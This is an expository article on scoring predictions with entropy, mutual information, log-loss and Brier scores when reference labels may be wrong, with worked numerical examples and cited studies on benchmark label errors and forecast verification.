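# Mutual information as a score for predictions of hard-to-verify labels

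## Entropy, mutual information and labels that may be wrong

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how much of a message gets through a noisy line. The same calculation can score predictions if we treat the facts as the message sent and the predictions as the message received. The score is then the number of bits of information the predictions give about the facts.

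Often nobody can look up the right answer, so a forecaster's probability or an AI model's verdict on a research plan is scored against a label written by a person or program. That label may be wrong, in which case a model that gives the better answer "is scored as wrong", as *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) puts it.

The truth, T, is the fact that the prediction is about, which people may never observe. The reference label, Y, is the recorded answer the scorer uses. The prediction or forecast, F, is either a choice, such as "true", or a probability for each possible answer. The scorer wants to know how F relates to T but can only see how F relates to Y.

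### How labels and truth come apart

Sometimes T is a definite fact, but the person or program that recorded it made a mistake. MedCalc is a set of test questions that ask a model to calculate a clinical score from a patient's notes, so most answers follow from a formula. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit in which five copies of an AI auditor checked the 1,047 test labels and flagged 279 (26.6%) as likely errors. Some labels rested on a misread detail in the notes, some rested on faulty logic in adding up the score, and others belonged to questions that had no answer. A flag doesn't prove an error, and the human check on the flags was small, though reviewers agreed with the auditor in all seven reviews.

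That error rate is unusually high, but nobody can assume a low one. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a language model for Arabic, includes an audit of 15 test sets that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets. The auditors checked only items where at least one strong model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that every model agreed with. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026), benchmark builders freeze their labels at release, and later benchmarks inherit those labels, including the errors.

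In other cases the truth can be found, but only late or at great expense. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), language models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the score depends on how closely those proposals match what the same research communities published in 2026. Scoring had to wait for those papers, and a match is still an imperfect measure of the quality of an idea, because a community can overlook a good one. Blind expert reviews provide some evidence against that worry here, since the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst.

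The hardest labels to verify are those where the "truth" is itself a human judgement. The benchmark of research proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, has to treat expert opinion as the answer key, although experts often disagree. In such cases there may be no single correct label for better measurement to converge on. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* illustrates the problem with a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people had marked the better reply. One AI arbitrator found 191 wrong labels among the suspicious pairs, while a majority of three arbitrators found 118. The arbitrators differed mainly in how strict they were before calling a label wrong. A scorer who still wants to use T in such a case has to define it, for instance as the verdict that most qualified judges would reach.

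### Surprise, entropy and divergence

If an answer y has probability p(y), the surprise on seeing it is $-\log_2 p(y)$ bits. The surprise is 0 bits for an answer with probability 1, 1 bit for probability one half, and about 3.32 bits for probability one tenth. The logarithm makes the surprise of seeing two independent answers equal to the sum of their separate surprises.

Entropy is the average surprise:

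$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

The entropy of a label Y measures the uncertainty about Y before anyone has seen a prediction. It is zero when one answer is certain, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$, when all k possible answers are equally likely. Entropy is 1 bit for labels that split evenly between "yes" and "no", and 0.469 bits for labels that are "no" nine times in ten.

Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, reaches the same formula by counting. There are roughly $2^{N H(Y)}$ possible lists of N labels with given frequencies when N is large. For a thousand evenly split labels that is about $2^{1000}$ lists, and for a thousand labels of which 900 are "no" it is roughly $2^{469}$. Identifying the actual list therefore takes much less information in the second case, even without a forecast.

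Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone has seen F:

$$H(Y|F) = -\sum_{f,y} p(f,y)\,\log_2 p(y|f)$$

Here p(f,y) is the probability that the prediction f and the label y occur together, and p(y|f) is the probability of y given f. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates the idea with playing cards. The suit of a random card has 2 bits of entropy. Learning that the card is red reduces this to 1 bit, but learning that it is a seven leaves it at 2, because a card's number gives no information about its suit.

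One more quantity compares two sets of probabilities for the same answers. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalized Shannon's definition, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence bears their names:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence measures the extra surprise per answer for someone who believes the probabilities Q when P is correct. In Chodrow's example, a player thinks all four suits are equally common, but somebody has removed the black cards. The divergence is then 1 bit per card. After a hundred draws, the player has seen only red cards, which those beliefs gave a probability of around $2^{-100}$, or one in $10^{30}$.

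The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when P and Q are swapped. If the answers split 50/50 but we believe they split 90/10, the divergence is 0.737 bits per answer. If they split 90/10 but we believe 50/50, it is 0.531.

### Mutual information, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time

Mutual information is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty that remains:

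$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|F) = \sum_{f,y} p(f,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f,y)}{p(f)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information measures how many bits of information F carries about Y. The sum on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often predictions and labels occur together with how often they would if they were independent but each kept its own frequencies. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses this form to score written text.

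Mutual information is a divergence, so it is never negative. It is zero only when F and Y are independent, and Chodrow points out that this makes it more sensitive than a correlation coefficient, which can be zero even for dependent variables. It is symmetric, so F carries as many bits about Y as Y does about F. It cannot exceed H(Y), because a prediction cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than there was to begin with.

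Take a predictor who judges statements as true or false. Half the statements are true, and the predictor is right 80% of the time on both kinds. To keep label error out of the way for now, suppose the scorer can see T itself. The joint probabilities are these:

| | F = "true" | F = "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = true** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **T = false** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

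Before the prediction, H(T) = 1 bit. After the prediction "true", the statement is true with probability 0.8 and false with probability 0.2. The surprises attached to those probabilities are 0.322 and 2.322 bits, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. The prediction "false" leaves the same amount. Hence H(T|F) = 0.722 and

$$I(F;T) = 1 - 0.722 = 0.278 \text{ bits.}$$

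The sum over pairs gives the same result. Each correct prediction contributes $\log_2(0.40/0.25) = 0.678$ bits and each wrong one contributes $\log_2(0.10/0.25) = -1.322$ bits, so one wrong prediction cancels nearly two correct ones. The average is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits.

A predictor who is right 80% of the time scores only 0.278 bits because a coin would be right 50% of the time and nobody reading the predictions can tell which 20% are wrong. Many people will find this score too low. Shannon addressed the same reaction in 1948 with the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Subtracting errors would also credit a line whose output is pure noise with 500 bits a second,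 since half its digits would be right by chance.

### Why accuracy misleads

Guesses can be right even more often when one answer is common. Suppose 90 out of 100 labels are "no". The table compares someone who answers "no" to everything with the predictor from the last example, which is still right on 80% of the "yes" items and 80% of the "no" items.

| Predictor | Right on the 90 "no" items | Right on the 10 "yes" items | Accuracy | I(F;Y) |
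|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 bits |
| Right on 80% of each kind | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0.105 bits |

Always predicting "no" gives the highest accuracy, but these predictions have zero mutual information with the labels. F is the same for every item, so H(Y|F) equals H(Y), which is 0.469 bits.

The other predictor predicts "no" for 74 items, and 72 of those really are "no", which leaves 0.179 bits of uncertainty about each. It predicts "yes" for 26 items, of which only 8 really are "yes". After a "yes" the uncertainty is 0.890 bits, *more* than the 0.469 bits at the start. The "yes" is still informative, because it gives a reader who was fairly sure of "no" good reason to doubt it. A single prediction can raise the uncertainty, but the average over all predictions can't be higher than the starting uncertainty. Here the average is 0.364 bits, so the mutual information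 is 0.469 − 0.364 = 0.105 bits.

This predictor's accuracy is 80% in both examples, but its score drops from 0.278 bits to 0.105. The score drops because most labels in the second example are easy to guess, which leaves less to learn. The predictor still distinguishes the two kinds of item equally well. A score in bits therefore means little without H(Y), and scores from data sets with different base rates are not directly comparable.

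Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, call this the accuracy paradox. They went through the possible tables of right and wrong answers for tasks with two, three and four classes, and found some with high accuracy that transmit little or no information. They also took a competition in which programs used magnetic recordings of the brain to identify which of five kinds of video a person was watching, and re-ranked the entries by information. The winner was 68.0% accurate and carried about 0.95 bits. An entry that was 62.2% accurate carried about 1.03 bits and would have come first, because it was better at separating short clips from long films.

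The gap between those two is small, and which entry deserved the prize depends on how the answers will be used. If each answer is a final decision and all mistakes are equally bad, accuracy is the right measure. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno limit their claim to tasks where the error count is not the main concern, such as a classifier whose output feeds a larger diagnostic system.

### Reworking the answers

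Can a forecaster raise the score by dressing up the same knowledge? The data-processing inequality is the theorem that rules this out. If someone makes a new report G out of F, without any further information about T, then

$$I(G;T) \le I(F;T).$$

G can be produced by a fixed rule or by one that involves chance. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that neither kind of processing can increase the information. In the words of *Quantum information theory*, "once information has been lost, it is gone forever". Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy may be easier to read, but it cannot restore a line that the first copy lost.

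Chodrow proves this by adding up the information that F and G together carry about T in two orders. Learning F first gives I(F;T), and G then adds nothing, because it depends only on F and perhaps some independent randomness. Learning G first gives I(G;T), and F then adds either nothing or a positive amount. Both orders give the same total, so I(G;T) cannot be larger than I(F;T).

Rounding forecasts to "true" or "false" discards information about which answers to trust. For example, a forecaster might judge the same evenly split statements, name the likelier answer each time, and give half of those answers a probability of 95% and the rest 65%. If the probabilities are accurate, 80% of the answers are right, and the full forecasts carry 0.390 bits. The rounded forecasts carry only 0.278 bits, as before.

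The inequality also applies to errors in the label. If a clerk's errors turn T into Y, and those errors depend on F only through T, then I(F;Y) cannot exceed I(F;T).

Reversible processing loses no information. If the 80% predictor swaps every "true" and "false", its accuracy falls to 20% but its mutual information stays at exactly 0.278 bits, since a reader who knows about the swap can reverse it. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno count this as a merit, because it reveals a program that has learned to separate the classes but mixed up their names. However, mutual information alone can't distinguish a good forecaster from a reliably wrong one, so a scorer also has to check whether the answers are swapped.

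## Scoring a probabilistic forecast in bits

Mutual information does not depend on the probabilities a forecaster states. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time but states 95% confidence in every answer provides 0.278 bits, the same as one who is right 80% of the time and states 80%. A reader who believes the 95% will still trust those answers too much. Log-loss does depend on the stated probabilities, and an exact identity connects it to mutual information.

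### Log-loss and honest reporting

Suppose a forecaster gives each possible answer y a probability q(y). The log-loss is the surprise of the recorded label Y under those probabilities:

$$L = -\log_2 q(Y)$$

A lower loss is better. The loss is 0.322 bits if the forecaster gave the recorded label a probability of 80%, 1 bit for 50%, and 4.322 bits for 5%. It is infinite for 0%.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose we paid forecasters one dollar times the probability they gave to the recorded label. A forecaster who believes "yes" has an 80% chance but reports a probability of r would expect to earn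 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r dollars. This is largest at r = 1, so the forecaster would maximize expected earnings by claiming to be certain of "yes".

Log-loss passes. If the forecaster believes the probabilities P and reports Q, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The report affects only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To see that this is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the answers with p(y) > 0 and working in natural logarithms,

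$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; -\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}-1\right) = 1-\sum_y q(y) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Equality requires q(y) = p(y) for every answer, so the honest report is the only best one.

This protection disappears if the reward is not proportional to the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football forecasting tournaments at the University of York, where people submit probabilities for each match. If only the winner gets a prize, people in second or third place near the end have a better chance of winning if they exaggerate their probabilities. MacKay had the opposite incentive when he led the first tournament with a few games to go, and he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. His remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance.

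### Uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration

The identity comes from applying the same algebra to groups of forecasts. Put all the items that received the forecast f in one group. Within it, the labels occur with frequencies p(y|f), while the forecaster stated the probabilities $q_f(y)$. The expected loss in that group is then

$$E[L\,|\,F=f] = H(Y|F=f) + D\big(p(\cdot|f)\,\|\,q_f\big).$$

Averaging over the groups, each weighted by how often its forecast occurs, turns the first term into the conditional entropy H(Y|F). By the definition of mutual information, H(Y|F) = H(Y) − I(F;Y). Hence

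$$E[L] = \underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I(F;Y)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_f p(f)\,D\big(p(\cdot|f)\,\|\,q_f\big)}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

The uncertainty depends only on the labels, so no forecaster can change it. The resolution is the information the forecasts carry about the labels, and it lowers the loss. The miscalibration is the extra loss from stating probabilities that don't match how often the labels then occur. All three parts concern the recorded label rather than the truth. The equation holds exactly for any forecaster, but estimates from a small sample can be well off.

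The table applies it to evenly split statements. Apart from the first row, every forecaster is right 80% of the time.

| Probability stated for the chosen answer | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both answers, on every item | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.278 | 0.132 | 0.854 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.722 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.278 | 0.202 | 0.924 |
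| 99% | 1 | 0.278 | 0.618 | 1.340 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.278 | infinite | infinite |

The forecaster who says 95% loses 0.074 bits on each correct answer and 4.322 bits on each wrong one. The average loss is 0.8 × 0.074 + 0.2 × 4.322 = 0.924 bits, which equals 1 − 0.278 + 0.202. At this level of confidence, the forecaster loses most of the benefit of the information. Just above 96%, the benefit falls to zero, and at higher confidence the forecaster scores worse than an uninformed person who always says 50%.

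That person is perfectly calibrated, which is why calibration alone is a poor measure of quality. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from machine-learning models, also notes that a predictor can have a small calibration error even when its probabilities are uninformative.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, credit the log score to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. Allan Murphy worked out the division into three parts in 1973, in weather forecasting, for the Brier score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. His derivation follows the steps above, with a general entropy and a general divergence in place of Shannon's. In this literature, "reliability" usually means the miscalibration term,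 so a *low* reliability is good.

Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, state the decomposition in bits for river forecasts. They call the resolution "correct information" and the miscalibration "wrong information". They also discuss the case in the last row of the table, where a forecast of exactly 200 cubic metres per second gives zero probability to every other flow, so its loss is infinite if the flow is 210. People still find such forecasts useful. According to Weijs and colleagues, this is because almost nobody takes them literally; users have learned how far off the forecasts tend to be, so they recalibrate them by silently spreading some probability over nearby values.

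### The gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, interpreted these bits as the growth rate of a gambler's money. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams before anyone else hears them, while bets are still available at even odds. If the wire has no noise, the gambler stakes everything each time and doubles the money with every bet, a growth rate of 1 bit per bet.

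Now suppose that the wire is right only 80% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest *expected* capital, 1.6 to the power N after N bets, but in a long series the gambler is almost sure to go broke. Kelly's gambler stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of the current capital instead. Each win multiplies it by 1 + ℓ and each loss by 1 − ℓ, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

$$G = 0.8\log_2(1+\ell) + 0.2\log_2(1-\ell).$$

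The growth rate is largest at ℓ = 0.6, where a win multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4. It is then 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits, which is the mutual information between the wire and the results. The money grows by about 21% per bet, and a hundred bets with 80 wins multiply it by about 235 million.

Kelly extended the analysis to races with any number of outcomes. If the odds are fair, so that a winning dollar returns 1/p(y) dollars, and the gambler divides the whole capital among the outcomes in proportion to the stated probabilities, the growth rate is H(Y) minus the expected log-loss. By the identity, this rate equals the mutual information minus the miscalibration. The gambler who believes the wire is right 95% of the time stakes 90% of the capital, which grows by 0.278 − 0.202 = 0.076 bits per bet, or 5.4%. The gambler who believes it is right 99% of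 the time loses about 21% of the capital per bet using the same wire. MacKay notes that many bettors stake only part of what Kelly's formula recommends, because overestimating one's edge loses so much money.

### The forecast as issued and the forecast after repair

Log-loss measures the forecast as issued, while mutual information measures how much information a user could get from it after recalibration, so the two can rank forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and says 95%, while another is right 70% of the time and says 70%. The second has the lower log-loss, 0.881 bits against 0.924, but the first provides more than twice as much information, 0.278 bits against 0.119. If every "95%" were replaced with "80%", the first would also have the lower log-loss.

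*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that this reading is exact. What the paper calls refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve by converting the stated probabilities into other probabilities. For log-loss, it equals H(Y|F). Miscalibration is the amount by which the best such rule reduces the expected loss. This suggests measuring both by fitting a simple recalibration rule on some resolved cases and comparing the log-loss before and after.

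A common rule for this is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to a power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the forecaster who says 95%, a β of 0.47 changes the odds from 19 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. Because temperature scaling fits only one number, it is unlikely to fit noise in the data, but it may miss a more complicated pattern of errors. The remaining loss is then too high, so subtracting it from H(Y) understates the mutual information. The cases used to fit β should be separate from those used to measure the result.

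Berta and colleagues used this to decide when to stop training image classifiers and models for tabular data. The two kinds of error reach their minimums at different times, because a network can become overconfident on new data while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart. Stopping where the loss after temperature scaling was lowest generally gave a lower final loss than stopping where the raw loss was lowest, though the advantage was less clear on small or easy datasets.

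Log-loss is the right score to report when people will act on the probabilities as they stand, or when too few cases have resolved to learn a correction from. Mutual information is more useful for comparing how informative different sources are, provided someone will recalibrate their predictions before use. It is also the natural choice when the predictions are answers without probabilities. However, a recalibration learned from last year's questions may not suit this year's.

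Reporting both miscalibration and resolution shows what kind of improvement to look for. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, applied a general version of the decomposition to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The survey's forecasts of inflation and growth are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and traced the drop in accuracy to a lack of resolution, so adjusting the next-quarter forecasts would not help. The forecasters would need better information.

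The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tried a similar separation for ordinary weather maps, which contain no probabilities. *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025) treats a map as an arrow from the usual climate to the predicted weather, in a space with one dimension per location. It splits the forecast error into an "information error", which lies along the direction of the true departure from climate, and a "noise error", which is perpendicular to that direction. The squares of these two errors add up to the square of the total error.

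Measuring the information error changed the assessment of GraphCast, a machine-learning model whose maps tend to be too smooth. Over a year of forecasts of pressure patterns about five kilometres up, GraphCast had a smaller total error than ECMWF's model. It also had the smaller information error, a lead equivalent to about 12 hours of extra forecast range. For temperature near the ground, GraphCast again had the smaller total error, but ECMWF's model did as well or better on the information error because much of GraphCast's apparent advantage came from its smoother maps.

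Halving every predicted departure from climate halves the ECMWF measure of information but leaves Shannon's mutual information unchanged, because a reader who knows about the halving can undo it. The two measures can therefore rank forecasts differently. At ten days, the average of ECMWF's 51 parallel forecasts had a correlation above 0.7 with the true departures, against about 0.6 for the single main forecast. Bonavita and Geer nevertheless report more information for the main forecast, 626 units against 549, because averaging shrinks the departures. If forecast and truth followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of ρ would correspond to $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits at each location, or at least 0.49 bits for the average and about 0.32 for the main forecast. The ECMWF figures are good evidence about smoothing, but they are not measured in bits.

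### Dividing by the entropy

Since a score in bits means little without H(Y), it is tempting to report the ratio

$$\text{skill} = \frac{I(F;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the starting uncertainty that the forecasts could remove. It runs from 0 for useless forecasts to 1 for perfect ones. A version for the forecast as issued subtracts the miscalibration from I(F;Y) first. For the forecaster who says 95%, the first ratio is 27.8% and the second only 7.6%.

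The ratio does not make data sets with different base rates comparable. Take the predictor who is right on 80% of the "yes" items and 80% of the "no" items:

| Share of "yes" labels | H(Y) | I(F;Y) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.278 | 27.8% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.105 | 22.3% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.012 | 14.7% |

The predictor tells the two kinds of item apart equally well throughout, but the skill falls by almost half. MacKay adds that dividing by a small baseline magnifies the differences between forecasters, and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different event frequencies. A skill of 100% may also be unattainable. Wheatcroft, in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, criticizes using such ratios for probabilistic forecasts, partly because the conditions from which a forecast starts are uncertain.

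For log-loss, subtracting one model's score from the other's is a good alternative to taking a ratio. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses a ratio for the Brier score but reports the difference in log score between two models. When both models are scored on the same items, H(Y) is the same for both and cancels, so the difference is already a meaningful number of bits. A report can also include the ratio, as long as it gives H(Y) too.

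### The case for the Brier score

The main alternative to log-loss is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability of "yes" and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Like log-loss, it is strictly proper. It is also popular for judging AI forecasters, and both *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the benchmark Prophet Arena, and *Foresight Arena* (2026) use it.

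The Brier score's main attraction is that it can't exceed 1 on a yes/no question, so one very bad forecast can't dominate the average. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 80%, and 80 are right. If the forecaster had said 99.9% on one of the 20 misses, the average log-loss would rise from 0.722 to 0.798 bits (about 11%), but the average Brier score would rise only from 0.160 to 0.164 (about 2%). This difference matters a great deal when an apparent miss may be a labeling error. Dawid and Musio show something similar for model fitting: under mild conditions, a single contaminated observation has a limited influence on a fit that minimizes the Brier score, but can have an unlimited influence on one that uses the log score.

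Some scorers keep log-loss but put a floor on the stated probability to avoid an infinite penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that log-loss is no longer proper if any probability below 0.001 is treated as 0.001. Someone who thinks an event has a 0.05% chance loses 9.97 bits if it happens, whether they report 0.05% or zero, but reporting zero gives a slightly lower loss if it doesn't happen. In fact, anyone whose belief is below about 0.27% gets a lower expected loss by reporting zero. For yes/no questions, a scorer can avoid this by limiting the stated probability at both ends, say to between 0.1% and 99.9%, before computing the loss for either outcome, so that reporting a more extreme probability than one believes gains nothing. The result still depends on where the limits are, so *RCProb* reports the Brier score alongside log-loss.

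The choice between the Brier score and log-loss matters more when small probabilities matter. Suppose the true frequency is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%. The Brier score adds the same penalty as it does for saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%, because the gap is 0.9 percentage points in both cases. The log-loss penalty is nearly ninety times larger in the first case. Log-loss suits an insurer, for whom being wrong by a factor of ten about a rare claim can be ruinous. If a decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%, saying 0.1% instead of 1% makes no difference.

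Supporters of log-loss have three further replies. The first is that log-loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. In MacKay's example, Brazil plays Ghana. One forecaster gives a Brazilian win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%, while another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gave the result a higher probability and so has the lower log-loss, 0.86 bits against 1. But the first has the lower Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20 in MacKay's version, because that forecaster spread the rest of the probability more evenly over things that did not happen. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that log-loss is essentially the only proper score that is local when there are more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, every score is local, since one probability fixes the other.

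Locality can be a drawback when the outcomes have an order, as river levels do. A forecast that puts its remaining probability close to the true level is more helpful than one that puts it far away, but log-loss gives both the same score if they assigned the true level the same probability.

The second reply is that log-loss is additive. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A forecaster could predict them directly, or first predict whether the first outcome will occur and, if it does not, which of the other two will. If the second outcome occurs, the log-loss is 1.737 bits for the direct forecast and 1 + 0.737 = 1.737 bits for the two-step forecast. The Brier score, summed over all outcomes, is 0.78 for the direct forecast and 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82 for the two-step forecast, so a scorer who uses it can change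 the total by splitting up a question.

Finally, an infinite penalty is accurate for Kelly's gambler, because anyone who stakes everything on an outcome that fails to happen has nothing left to bet. This argument is persuasive only where gains and losses compound. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every time, and the logarithm is irrelevant. Weijs and colleagues point out that a reservoir operator is in much the same position, since a bad month loses some water but does not end the business.

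For hard-to-verify labels, reporting both scores takes little effort. If the scores rank two forecasters differently, the scorer should first check the labels of the few items with the largest log-loss.

### Every proper score has its own entropy

The three-part identity does not require a logarithm. For any proper score expressed as a loss, Dawid and Musio define the entropy of a set of probabilities P as the expected loss of someone who believes P and reports it. The divergence is the extra expected loss from reporting other probabilities. The information that F carries about Y is the entropy of Y minus its average entropy once F is known. With log-loss, these definitions give Shannon's entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and mutual information.

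For a yes/no question, the Brier score has the entropy p(1 − p) and the divergence (p − q)². The error rate fits the same pattern. Its entropy is the probability of the less likely answer, because a person who has to name one answer will name the more likely one. The table covers the forecaster who says 95% and is right 80% of the time, on statements split evenly between true and false.

| | Log-loss (bits) | Brier score | Error rate |
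|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty** | 1.000 | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| **Information** | 0.278 | 0.0900 | 0.30 |
| **Miscalibration** | 0.202 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| **Score** | 0.924 | 0.1825 | 0.20 |

In each column, the score equals the uncertainty minus the information plus the miscalibration. The error rate has no miscalibration here because 95% and 80% lead to the same answer.

This helps explain the accuracy paradox. In the earlier example, 10% of the labels are "yes", and only 8 of the 26 items predicted "yes" really are "yes". "No" is the likelier answer even after a "yes" prediction, so the predictions never change the best guess, and the information measured by error rate is exactly zero. The same predictions carry 0.105 bits, and 0.015 on the Brier scale. Dawid and Musio note that if a score is strictly proper, the information measure based on it is zero *only* for independent variables. The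 error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to an honest forecast of 80% and an exaggerated one of 95%.

Dawid and Musio show that almost any problem in which someone chooses an action and then suffers a loss produces a proper score, and with it its own information measure. The score is the loss that results from taking the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. The information measure is the average loss that a user avoids by seeing the forecasts and using them well.

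All these measures agree when one forecast is a garbled version of another, meaning that someone could produce it by adding randomness to the other. Bröcker shows that the garbled forecast cannot have the higher resolution under any proper score. When neither forecast is a garbled version of the other, the ranking can depend on the score. A scorer who knows which decision the forecasts will serve should then use the loss from that decision. When the uses are unknown, Shannon's measure is the better default because its bits add up across questions however someone divides them.

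## What a score means when the label is noisy

A forecaster who is right 80% of the time will usually match the recorded labels less often than that if some of the labels are wrong. The simplest way to work out how much less is to treat the label as a copy of the truth with errors introduced, like a message sent over Shannon's noisy channel. For a yes/no question, this model has two parameters, the probability that the labeller records a true "yes" as "no" and the probability of the reverse error. These can differ. For example, a referee who skims mathematical proofs will pass many faulty ones but reject few good ones.

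### The information ceiling

Assume for now that the label errors are unrelated to the prediction. Among items with the same true answer, the labeller is then just as likely to make a mistake when the forecaster was right as when the forecaster was wrong. The data-processing inequality gives two limits:

$$I(F;Y) \le I(F;T) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(F;Y) \le I(T;Y).$$

The first is the limit already given for a clerk's errors. The second follows in the same way, because F gives no further information about Y once T is known.

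This second limit is the information ceiling, the highest score in bits that a predictor could get on the label by knowing only the truth. It depends on the base rate and the label errors but not on the forecaster. If a forecaster scores above it in a large sample, the assumption has failed, perhaps because the forecaster and the labeller make the same mistakes.

Suppose the statements are again evenly split, a forecaster is right 80% of the time, and a clerk flips 10% of the labels at random. The forecast matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the items. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.827 bits, so the measured information is 0.173 bits, compared with 0.278 bits with clean labels. Even someone who knew every true answer would not know which labels the clerk had flipped. That leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty,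 so the ceiling is 0.531 bits.

| Label error rate | Agreement with the label | I(F;Y) | Ceiling, I(T;Y) | I(F;Y) ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.278 | 1.000 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 77% | 0.222 | 0.714 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.173 | 0.531 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.096 | 0.278 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.042 | 0.119 | 0.35 |

The same error rate does more damage when one answer is rare. If only 10 of 100 statements are true, a clerk with a 10% error rate records "yes" for 9 of the 10 true statements and 9 of the 90 false ones, so half of the "yes" labels are wrong. The labels have 0.680 bits of entropy, but the ceiling is 0.211 bits. The predictor who is right on 80% of each kind of item scores 0.105 bits against the true answers and 0.043 bits against the recorded labels.

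### Why dividing by the ceiling is not a correction

Label noise shrinks different scores by different factors, so dividing the measured information by the ceiling does not give the forecaster's real share of the uncertainty about the truth. With 10% label errors, the ratio is 0.173 ÷ 0.531 = 0.33, about a sixth higher than the real share of 0.278. In this symmetric case the ratio is always too high, and it approaches 0.36 as the error rate approaches 50%. When only 10% of the statements are true, however, the ratio is too low, at 0.204 against a real share of 0.223.

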